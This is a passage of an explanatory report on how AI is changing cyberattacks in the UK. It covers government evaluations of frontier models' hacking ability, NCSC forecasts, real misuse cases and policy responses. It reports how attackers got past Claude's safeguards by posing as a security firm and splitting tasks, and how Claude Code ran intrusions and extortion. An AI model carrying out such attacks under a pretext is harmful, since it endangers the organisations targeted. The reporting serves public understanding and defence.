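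A weaker link is possible. Spyware on an executive's phone could reveal passwords to a company's network, and investigators might never discover how the attacker got them. Criminals also use commercial testing tools such as Cobalt Strike, so part of the wider trade may well contribute to ransomware attacks. But a rise in the number of governments buying spyware would not measure that contribution. To show a connection, the NCSC would need to publish how many of its nationally significant incidents involved a bought tool, and what kind of tool it was.

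## Why did officials expect AI to change cyberattacks?

Officials expected AI to change cyberattacks because it was speeding up the work of finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them, which used to need rare skill. Many organisations are slow to install patches, so faster attackers would have more flaws to use and longer to use them. In April 2026 the main evidence came from one AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. It had done extremely well in tests, but the British government had tried it only on simulated networks that nobody was defending.

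### The race to patch

If an attacker discovers a flaw first, everyone who uses the program is exposed until the maker learns of it, writes a patch and gets customers to install it. A maker that finds the flaw first can have a patch ready before any attacker knows about it. But releasing the patch reveals the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of its model, calls the patch "a roadmap to the bug". Attackers can compare the program before and after the update, work out what the maker fixed, and write an exploit for machines that still run the old version.

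According to the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the time attackers took to exploit a flaw after its disclosure had already shrunk to days.

In an invented example, a software maker releases a patch on day 0, and attackers need 10 days to turn it into a working exploit. AI then cuts that time to one day. The table shows how long four customers are exposed.

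| When the customer installs the patch | Exploit takes 10 days | Exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| After 12 hours | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| After 5 days | Not exposed | 4 days |
| After 40 days | 30 days | 39 days |
| Never | From day 10 onwards | From day 1 onwards |

The customer who patches after five days used to be safe but no longer is. For the customer who takes 40 days, the larger problem is the number of flaws. If easier discovery raises the number of serious patches from 10 a year to 30, that customer's total exposure, counting each flaw separately, rises from 300 days a year to 1,170. It would reach 900 even if exploits still took 10 days to write.

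Software makers can use the same tools to shorten the time their customers are exposed. If an AI model finds a flaw before a product's release instead of three years after, no customer runs the faulty version and attackers get no patch to study. In older products, the maker has a better chance of finding the flaw before an attacker does, and AI may help it write the fix in three days instead of 30. That fix protects only the customers who install it. Attackers can study each patch to find another way into machines that don't have it, so a surge of fixes can leave customers who are slow to install them worse off for a while.

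### What Anthropic published about Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026. The company attributed the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and had not trained it specifically to hack.

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and gave the model a short instruction that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. If it found one, it wrote a report with a demonstration. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then removed the trivial findings.

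A thousand runs of the search on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced dozens of findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

Mythos improved most clearly on earlier models in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. They also tested it on the kind of work an attacker does after a patch comes out, giving it 100 known flaws in the Linux operating system. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for exploits in the evening and had them by morning, which supports Jarvis's point that AI lowers the barrier to entry.

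Mythos found flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence.

Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret. It published digital fingerprints of some of its reports so it could later prove that they existed in April.

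Anthropic gave only a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. They might not have long to do this, because Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finalising a comparable model, also for a small set of companies.

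### The government's tests

Anthropic sells AI models and had an interest in impressive results, so independent tests were more credible. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In some of the tasks, a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025.

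AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to see whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial systems.

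These ranges were easier targets than a well-run company. They had no defensive tools and nobody monitoring them, and the model started with access to the network. A success rate of three in ten is enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but on a monitored network any of the seven failures might alert the security team. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

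A newer version soon did better, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. By then GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI later put the number at 3.

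### Was Jarvis right about Mythos?

Jarvis told the Glasgow conference that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days "across major operating systems". Anthropic's claim of thousands also included flaws in web browsers and "a range of other important pieces of software", so Jarvis may have greatly overstated the number in operating systems.

The figure of "thousands" was also uncertain. By the time of the announcement, human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from these reviews to more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of slightly less serious ones, but acknowledged that they could not be certain. The 198 reports may not have been typical, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings to the reviewers first.

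Jarvis also spoke of "critical flaws" that human experts and automated tools had missed for over two decades. He seems to have merged two cases. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD is old enough, but it lets an attacker crash a machine rather than take it over. Carlini and colleagues say that every automated tool and human reviewer missed a flaw in FFmpeg, a program that processes video, but it had been a vulnerability for only 16 years and they did not consider it critical. Experts had checked both pieces of software many times, though, so Jarvis was right that old flaws had survived a lot of scrutiny.

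### How the NCSC's view changed

In January 2024, the NCSC predicted in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would help attackers mainly with deception. AI would make phishing more convincing by removing the spelling and translation mistakes that often give it away. It would also help attackers research their targets and sort through stolen data. The NCSC thought that finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits would still depend on human experts in the near term. For organised criminals and companies that sell to states, it predicted only "minimal uplift" in malicious software and exploits. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and the NCSC warned that one could change the outlook for zero-days.

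By May 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre thought the most significant development would very probably be AI's help in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It also thought a "digital divide" would almost certainly open between systems that kept pace with AI-assisted attackers and a large number that did not. But it judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027, because skilled people would still have to take part.

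Eleven months later, Mythos completed an automated attack from start to finish in AISI's simulation. This made the forecast look much less likely to hold, but did not refute it, because the forecast was about advanced attacks in the real world. The NCSC had also correctly predicted in 2025 that "technical surprise is likely".

The ministers' letter to businesses on 15 April 2026, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), was more urgent. The ministers wrote that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI was becoming able to do such work. They called Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model AISI had assessed. A week later, Ofcom, the communications regulator, described the same evaluation to operators of essential services and called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities.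 Each description fits part of the evidence, since AISI had reported "continued improvement" on individual tasks and "significant improvement" on long attacks.

The letter also said that AI's capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI's figures cover only the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, which means nearly a sixfold increase in a year, compared with eightfold if it doubles every four months. The ministers may have rounded down, or they may have seen a newer estimate that included Mythos, which beat the earlier trend.

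AISI's measure was reaching its limit. Only six of its tasks took a human eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time. AISI could tell that the model had improved quickly, but not how far its abilities extended beyond those tasks.

In May the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposed flaws that had built up over decades. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* adds that some older technology might no longer be viable if nobody could secure it. Computer Weekly reported that Whitehouse expected a "forced correction" across all types of software. The patch wave is the second effect in the invented example, where the number of patches hurts the slow customer more than the speed of the exploits does.

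On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that they expected frontier AI models to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which Horne co-signed and the American National Security Agency published.

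The agencies' statement is unclear about what was months away. CyberScoop took it to mean that models with advanced hacking skills would become available to the public, but the agencies did not write that. Elsewhere in the statement, they made the more modest claim that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months. They cited no tests or incidents. They advised patching faster, replacing unsupported systems and limiting access, and admitted that none of this advice was new.

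### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, compared Mythos with the trend in AI models' abilities across about 15 sets of tests, mostly of exploit writing. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was roughly seven months ahead. The uncertainty was wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even the low end was a clear advance. Some critics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests and the launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos, while others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

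The critics had a better case about Mythos's ability to find flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

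Serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 major organisations rose to 262% above the 2025 average in May 2026, but Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase was due to a better model. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

The curl result also supports the more hopeful view that if developers keep scanning a program and fixing the flaws they find, a stronger model will have fewer left to discover. Carlini and colleagues compare AI to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now an important part of how developers secure software. The Anthropic researchers likewise expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, though they say attackers could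 have the advantage at first.

There were signs by the summer that AI was speeding up the search for security flaws. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. An NCSC official said the government was finding vulnerabilities "that would have taken weeks or months to find", according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that government pilots had helped to fix more than 1,000 flaws by October. AI can also help defenders once an attacker is inside a network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* mentions joint guidance from AISI and the NCSC on using AI to sort through alerts and isolate suspicious programs.

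Other experts thought the outcome depended on unpatched systems. A browser that updates itself overnight can be fixed within a day of its maker finding a flaw. A factory may have to wait months to stop its machines, and a device whose maker has gone out of business will never get a patch. Horne took this view in November, when he said that AI let people find and exploit vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long" rather than creating new kinds of attack, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*.

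AI probably helps defenders where makers can fix software quickly and deliver the update automatically, but helps attackers where makers can't. A company often has both kinds of system on the same network, so an intruder who gets in through an old server may be able to reach well-maintained ones. In July the NCSC warned that frontier AI could shift the balance in favour of attackers, FutureScot reported, whereas Horne had told the April conference that it could prove a net positive for defence. Both statements depended on how well organisations looked after their systems.

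### Stronger models since April

Restricting access to a model helps only until others catch up. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model without the developer's supervision. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. They were also cheaper. A full attempt at one of the ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not match the recent jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

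AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The simulated company had stronger security than the one in The Last Ones, and the designers had not planted a way in. In December AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, Mathur wrote in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had the best result on The Last Ones in The Decoder's summer account of AISI's tests.

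GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That running cost would not deter many criminals.

These results weaken the objection that AI had succeeded only against networks with no defences, but do not remove it. Zero Energy had automated protection software on its machines, but no person or AI was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services.

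Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. One reason is that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, as he noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He expected open-weight models to reach similar abilities during 2027.

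Haigh advised organisations to take systems offline if they could not scan, patch or monitor them, and to deal with vulnerabilities in the rest within hours rather than days. In the invented example, only the customer who installed the patch within 12 hours stayed safe after exploits became faster.

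## How much have attackers used AI so far?

Attackers of every kind use AI, but mostly to do familiar things faster and more cheaply. AI probably had little to do with the doubling that Jarvis cited, and the NCSC saw no new kind of attack in the year that followed. Signs of a larger effect appeared in the autumn of 2026, when the agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks.

### Could AI have caused the doubling?

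The 204 incidents date from September 2024 to August 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The models available to attackers during that period were much weaker, and for the first seven months no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. Weaker models could still help with simpler work, and the NCSC had already written in January 2024 that all types of attacker were using AI to some degree.

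The agency said in its 2025 review that hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to research targets, trick people into giving them access, avoid detection and sort through stolen data, according to The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns*. They also used the models to help look for vulnerabilities and write exploits. CPO Magazine adds that some groups ran fully automated phishing campaigns against specific people, and some hijacked other people's access to AI models in the cloud. But it also reports that these groups were not yet using AI to innovate in significant ways.

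In the passages that newspapers quoted, the NCSC did not attribute the record number of incidents to AI. However, in May 2025 its director of operations, Paul Chichester, said that AI was "increasing the volume of threats" (NCSC, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*). The agency's figures for that year show no such increase, since reports fell by 12% and the number of incidents handled stayed flat.

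The count fell to 80 as the models improved. It should have kept rising if AI was instead making each attack more damaging, for example by helping intruders move through a network unnoticed. The NCSC may have graded incidents differently in the two years, which weakens this argument, but a change in grading would have had to hide a large effect.

The known details of individual attacks also suggest that AI was not essential. Marks & Spencer's chairman told MPs in July 2025 that the attackers had got in through impersonation, which criminals used long before AI. At least 29 of the year's incidents came from three flaws in widely used products. Attackers may have used AI to polish an email or write a few lines of code in many of the 204 cases, though nobody can say how many. AI is unlikely to explain much of the rise of 115 cases.

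### What the NCSC saw in the year to August 2026

The NCSC published a separate assessment of AI, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), alongside its 2026 review. The agency could draw on classified intelligence, so it had much more evidence than outside researchers do. It found that AI was helping attackers gather information about targets, prepare fraudulent messages, find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, Novyny.LIVE reported. The people directing these operations still played an important part.

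According to techUK, none of the AI use that the NCSC had observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. But AI could still make existing kinds of attack more damaging, for example by letting an attacker break into 100 companies through an old flaw instead of 10. The NCSC was worried about this, and judged in the review's chapter on the subject, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI was highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks.

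The review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, which ITPro lists as phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, and the exploitation of public-facing applications and of remote services. The figure is very useful to a company deciding what to fix first, but it is poor evidence of how much attackers use AI, because it shows how intruders got in and not whether AI helped them. A phishing email that AI wrote still counts as phishing, and an AI agent that logs in with a stolen password is still misusing a valid account. The other 12% of incidents need not have involved anything new either.

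The NCSC also said that Russian hackers had been adapting and retraining open-source models to suit their intelligence needs, which spared them the cost of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The agency judged that China probably intended to use AI against critical services and was the best placed to do so. This judgement does not mean that China has already attacked British services this way.

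Chinese state media rejected the claims about China. In Global Times' *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy said that Western countries had done the most to turn AI into a weapon. The newspaper cited a Financial Times report from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency deploy Mythos for offensive operations, though it was unclear whether the company's engineers were assisting in active operations. British accounts of which states use AI in attacks are incomplete because they leave out Britain's allies, but Xiao's criticism doesn't show that the NCSC is wrong about Chinese hackers.

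### The best-documented cases

In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's national incident response team, described a malicious program called LameHug. Attackers had emailed it to government officials in messages that appeared to come from a ministry. The program sent written instructions to an open-weight AI model on a public hosting service, then ran the commands the model returned, which collected details of the infected computer and copied documents. CERT-UA linked the program with moderate confidence to APT28, the GRU group behind the router campaign.

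A programmer could have done in advance almost everything that AI did in LameHug. Fetching the commands from a model might help the program get past security software that looks for fixed patterns, because the commands can vary. But the program stops working if it cannot reach the model.

The following month, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for ways in, collected passwords and helped break into networks. It then analysed the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and some demands exceeded $500,000. One person could now do work that might once have taken a small gang. The attacks happened before the end of the reporting year in which the British count doubled.

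Anthropic disclosed a more ambitious operation in November 2025. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few. To get round the model's safeguards, they told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

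Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. But people made important decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it and which data to take. They also had to catch Claude's mistakes. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers relied mainly on ordinary, freely available testing tools, which fits the NCSC's finding that AI had not created a new class of attack.

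Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the server addresses and other technical traces they needed to check its account. The company had an interest in showing how capable its model was, but it also had to admit that spies had misused the model in a real campaign.

The largest number comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. According to ITPro, the company said that a group it calls Vapor Panda had used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone told ITPro that this was one of the "more tangible examples" of AI use in activity linked to China.

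Vapor Panda's rate averages about 18 organisations a day. Breaking into all of them would be extraordinary, but the number is much less impressive if "attacks" includes failed attempts, because simple scanning programs could probe thousands of networks a day long before AI agents existed. In its account, ITPro doesn't say how many attacks succeeded or which parts of them the agents handled.

### Why victims rarely know

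A hacked company sees what happened on its own network. Attackers usually use AI elsewhere, so investigators have to infer that use from traces like these.

| Trace | What the victim can see | How strongly it points to AI |
|---|---|---|
| A phishing email | Fluent, well-researched text | Hardly at all, because a good writer could have produced it |
| Activity on the network | Logins and commands, perhaps in very quick succession | Weakly, because ordinary scripts are also fast |
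| A malicious program | Code that may have the style or comments typical of an AI model | Moderately, but an attacker can remove the signs |
| A program that contacts an AI model | The instructions inside it and its connection to the model | Strongly |
| The attacker's conversations with a model | Nothing | Conclusively, but only the attacker or an AI company has the record |

LameHug's use of AI was easy to recognise because the program contacted a model from the victim's computer. In the Polish energy attack, investigators suspected that AI had written one of the destructive programs, but only because they were able to examine it. Anthropic could describe the two Claude campaigns in detail because the attackers used its service, but the victims would have struggled to do so.

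No AI company has such a record when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, as the Russian hackers who retrain open models presumably can. Criminals who buy access to a commercial model through an illegal reseller are also harder to identify. The known cases are therefore those where someone was able to notice the AI use, and they may not be typical. They probably overrepresent users of Claude, since Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes what it finds.

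Victims also have little reason to investigate whether an attacker used AI, because the work of removing the intruder, restoring their systems and closing the way in is much the same either way. Even proof of AI use would not show that the attack would have failed without it.

These difficulties slightly weaken the NCSC's finding about new classes of attack, because the finding covers only the AI use that the agency observed. But an entirely new kind of attack would probably have attracted attention whatever tools the attackers used. It is much harder to know how many ordinary attacks AI made possible. Press accounts of the 2026 review do not give a figure for how many of the 337 incidents involved AI, and any such figure would be a minimum.

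### More flaws found, but little sign of more exploitation

By November 2026, the discovery of vulnerabilities had increased, but experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the core of Linux had patched more than a thousand in October alone, according to Martin. If AI was helping attackers find vulnerabilities as quickly as officials had feared, exploitation should have risen too.

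The danger is smaller than the number of patches suggests. Linux developers treat almost any bug fix as a possible security fix, so many of the thousand flaws were probably useless to attackers. Attackers have also historically used only a small fraction of published vulnerabilities. A higher count can even be good news if defenders find and fix the flaws first.

Horne's best recent example of the threat was PHP2Shell, a set of vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The NCSC sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Flaws in one piece of software can therefore expose organisations across the country, but an alert about a flaw doesn't mean that anyone has used it.

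Attackers may simply not need the new flaws, since the NCSC's 88% figure suggests that the familiar routes still work well.

Test results also overstate what an ordinary criminal can do with a public model. OpenAI said the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra had stricter protections than the one AISI tested, and that customers had to pass extra checks for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* ("OpenAI's new AI model beats the UK's most advanced cyber test in five hours"). The test also had a narrower goal than a ransomware attack, since the models had to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password, according to Help Net Security. A ransomware gang has to find data worth stealing, disrupt the business and collect the money.

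The tests may also understate the danger, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It noted that a person steering the model could improve the results, and people steered the AI this way in Anthropic's espionage case. A hint from an experienced hacker might be enough to get a model past a point where it would get stuck on its own.

### The rise since September

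On 24 November 2026, three weeks after the review came out, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents that involved "agentic offensive frameworks". This software lets AI agents carry out the steps of an attack with ordinary hacking tools. Its developers intended it for red teams.

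Attackers reportedly used Artex, the framework that attracted the most attention, to compromise the European Commission. The FBI has since launched an effort called Countershift against attacks that use tools like Artex, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Costs were falling because attackers could combine the widely available frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. In May 2025 the NCSC had judged it highly likely that AI tools would enable a wider range of attackers to break into networks, and the spread of Artex looks like an early case. But the agency stressed that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. The frameworks made attackers faster and more persistent, so organisations had less time to fix their own mistakes.

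The rise does not necessarily contradict what experts had said at the start of the month. They were comparing the surge in newly found vulnerabilities with how often attackers exploited them. The NCSC later warned about agents that targeted weaknesses defenders already knew about, and such attacks can become more common without attackers using any of the new flaws. The incidents behind the warning also happened too late to be counted in the 2026 review, which covered the year to August.

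The size of the rise is unclear because, in Martin's account, the NCSC gave no numbers. A marked rise from a handful of cases could still be small. Some of the rise may also reflect better recognition, since investigators who know what traces Artex leaves can identify AI-assisted attacks that they would have missed in the spring. But the NCSC's incident staff helped write the warning, so it probably rests on cases they had handled and is better evidence than a forecast.

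A few days later, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, left millions of claimants unable to use many of its online services. It may be Britain's most disruptive AI-assisted attack so far. The disruption was in its fifth day when TRT Haber, the news site of Turkey's public broadcaster, reported on it at the start of December. The government had not said who was responsible.

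By the NCSC's definitions, this attack could well count as highly significant, because it seriously affected both central government and a large number of people. It would fall in the year to August 2027. TRT Haber calls it AI-assisted but doesn't explain what the AI did, which could be anything from drafting an email to running most of the intrusion. The attack shows that an AI-assisted attack can cause harm on a national scale, but until the government publishes more, it is unclear whether the attackers needed AI to cause it.

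### The forecast for 2028

By November 2026, officials had turned their April warning into a forecast with a date. The NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, and it expected China and Russia to use AI routinely in their operations by then. Its June forecast was about attackers using AI against known vulnerabilities in old infrastructure technology, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

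"Highly likely" is defined in British intelligence assessments as a probability of about 80% to 90%. techUK wrote only that such an attack would "likely" happen, which on the same scale means 55% to 75%. The headline of the agency's press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), gives no probability and describes the country as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

A single ransomware attack would fulfil the forecast, even if AI contributed as little as it did to LameHug. The review's pessimistic scenario for 2028 would matter far more. Novyny.LIVE reported that in this scenario, powerful AI tools reach inexperienced attackers as well as state hackers, and attacks become more numerous and more complex. The NCSC still expected defenders to keep a "structural advantage", because they control the systems under attack and can change them, but it warned that they would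 have to invest to use it.

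## What did the government do, and is it enough?

In Glasgow, the government promised £90 million, a voluntary pledge for large companies, and national defences that it would build with AI firms. By early December 2026, it had launched the pledge and set aside money for the defences. But it had not published the plan meant to coordinate these measures, and regulators were unlikely to enforce its new cyber security law before 2028. The precautions it recommends would stop many attacks, but only a small minority of British organisations hold the certificate that shows they have taken them, and most have no legal duty to do so.

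### The money and the delayed plan

The £90 million would be spent over three years through existing schemes, partly to help small and medium-sized businesses. In December the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* described £90 million for these businesses as support for a new ban on ransom payments. This is probably the same money, since the amount and purpose closely match April's.

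Jarvis said in April that a National Cyber Action Plan would give the details that summer. The plan was already late then. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government first meant to publish it by the end of 2025. Officials were close to publishing it in July 2026 when Keir Starmer resigned as Prime Minister. They then missed a mid-November date and set a new one of 9 December. The similarly named Government Cyber Action Plan, published in January 2026 with £210 million in funding, covers only the public sector's own systems.

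On 3 December, ministers announced the new plan's best-known measure, a planned ban on ransom payments by hospitals, councils, schools and operators of critical national infrastructure. Other businesses could still pay, but medium and large ones would have to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours and disclose any payment, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. Both measures need a new law, which the government expects to introduce in 2027.

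Ministers hope the ban on ransom payments will make criminals lose interest in victims who cannot pay. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports that some participants at a RUSI workshop in early 2025 doubted this, because most gangs attack whoever they can get into and British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world's total. Fewer than 30% of victims worldwide paid in 2025, so the ban would change the outcome only for a minority. But that minority could include a hospital with no usable backups, which would lose its quickest way to recover.

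### Who signed the pledge?

Companies that sign the government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026) make three commitments:

1. They make cyber security a responsibility of the board, follow a government code of practice, and train every board member within three months and then every year.
2. They register for the NCSC's Early Warning service within a month.
3. They check which of their suppliers hold a Cyber Essentials certificate and take a "risk-based approach" to requiring one.

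The third is weaker than the version Jarvis announced in April, when he said signatories would "demand" that their suppliers be certified. A company can now decide that most of its suppliers pose too little risk to need a certificate.

Ministers launched the pledge, which nobody enforces, on 7 July with 70 signatories, including 20 major government suppliers that had received a separate invitation. Fewer than 15 signatories were among Britain's 350 largest listed companies, although ministers had written to the chair and chief executive of all 350 eight months earlier, according to The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms*. Marks & Spencer signed. By September the total had passed 140, according to a newsletter from DCMS (2026), the culture and digital department that took over the work in July.

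### Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre

Jarvis told AI companies in April that off-the-shelf products would not secure the country's most important networks, and asked them to develop defences with the government. The main result so far is Cyber Shield, which the government announced in July. It allocated £60 million for a first phase in the autumn Budget.

NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response". In principle, an AI agent would detect a weakness or suspicious activity on a network, assess whether it was dangerous, and then act, for example by changing a setting or cutting off an infected machine. The programme will run for five years. According to the trade association techUK, the NCSC provides the central platform and the data, and private companies build the defensive tools. In November techUK was still asking the government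 how its members could take part, so much of the practical work had evidently not begun.

An automated agent that wrongly cuts off a hospital's computer could do as much harm as an intruder. ITPro's coverage of NCSC advice on such agents says defenders should first identify the actions that are least risky to automate. A commentator quoted by SecurityWeek warned that the agents would be only as good as an organisation's data and access controls, and that if these are poor, AI could amplify existing weaknesses.

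The Budget also included £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre at the NCSC, which will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. In a similar but smaller pilot called Project DROMOS, the NCSC used frontier AI on government code and found hundreds of potential flaws. Somebody still has to confirm and fix each one, and the organisations with the oldest systems are likely to have the most flaws and the fewest people to fix them. Galbraith (2026), in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, likewise argues that the success of the two programmes depends on execution as well as technology.

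### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill is the government's main attempt to make companies improve their security by law. It would update regulations from 2018 that cover energy, transport, water, health and some digital services. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, an article on a site for legal commentary, lists four additions:

- data centres
- managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT
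- companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity demand, such as networks of car chargers
- suppliers that regulators designate as critical

An attack on Synnovis, which analyses blood and other samples for the NHS, shows why suppliers matter. It led to the cancellation of about 11,000 appointments and cost the public an estimated £32.7 million. Managed service providers attract attackers because one break-in can give access to many customers.

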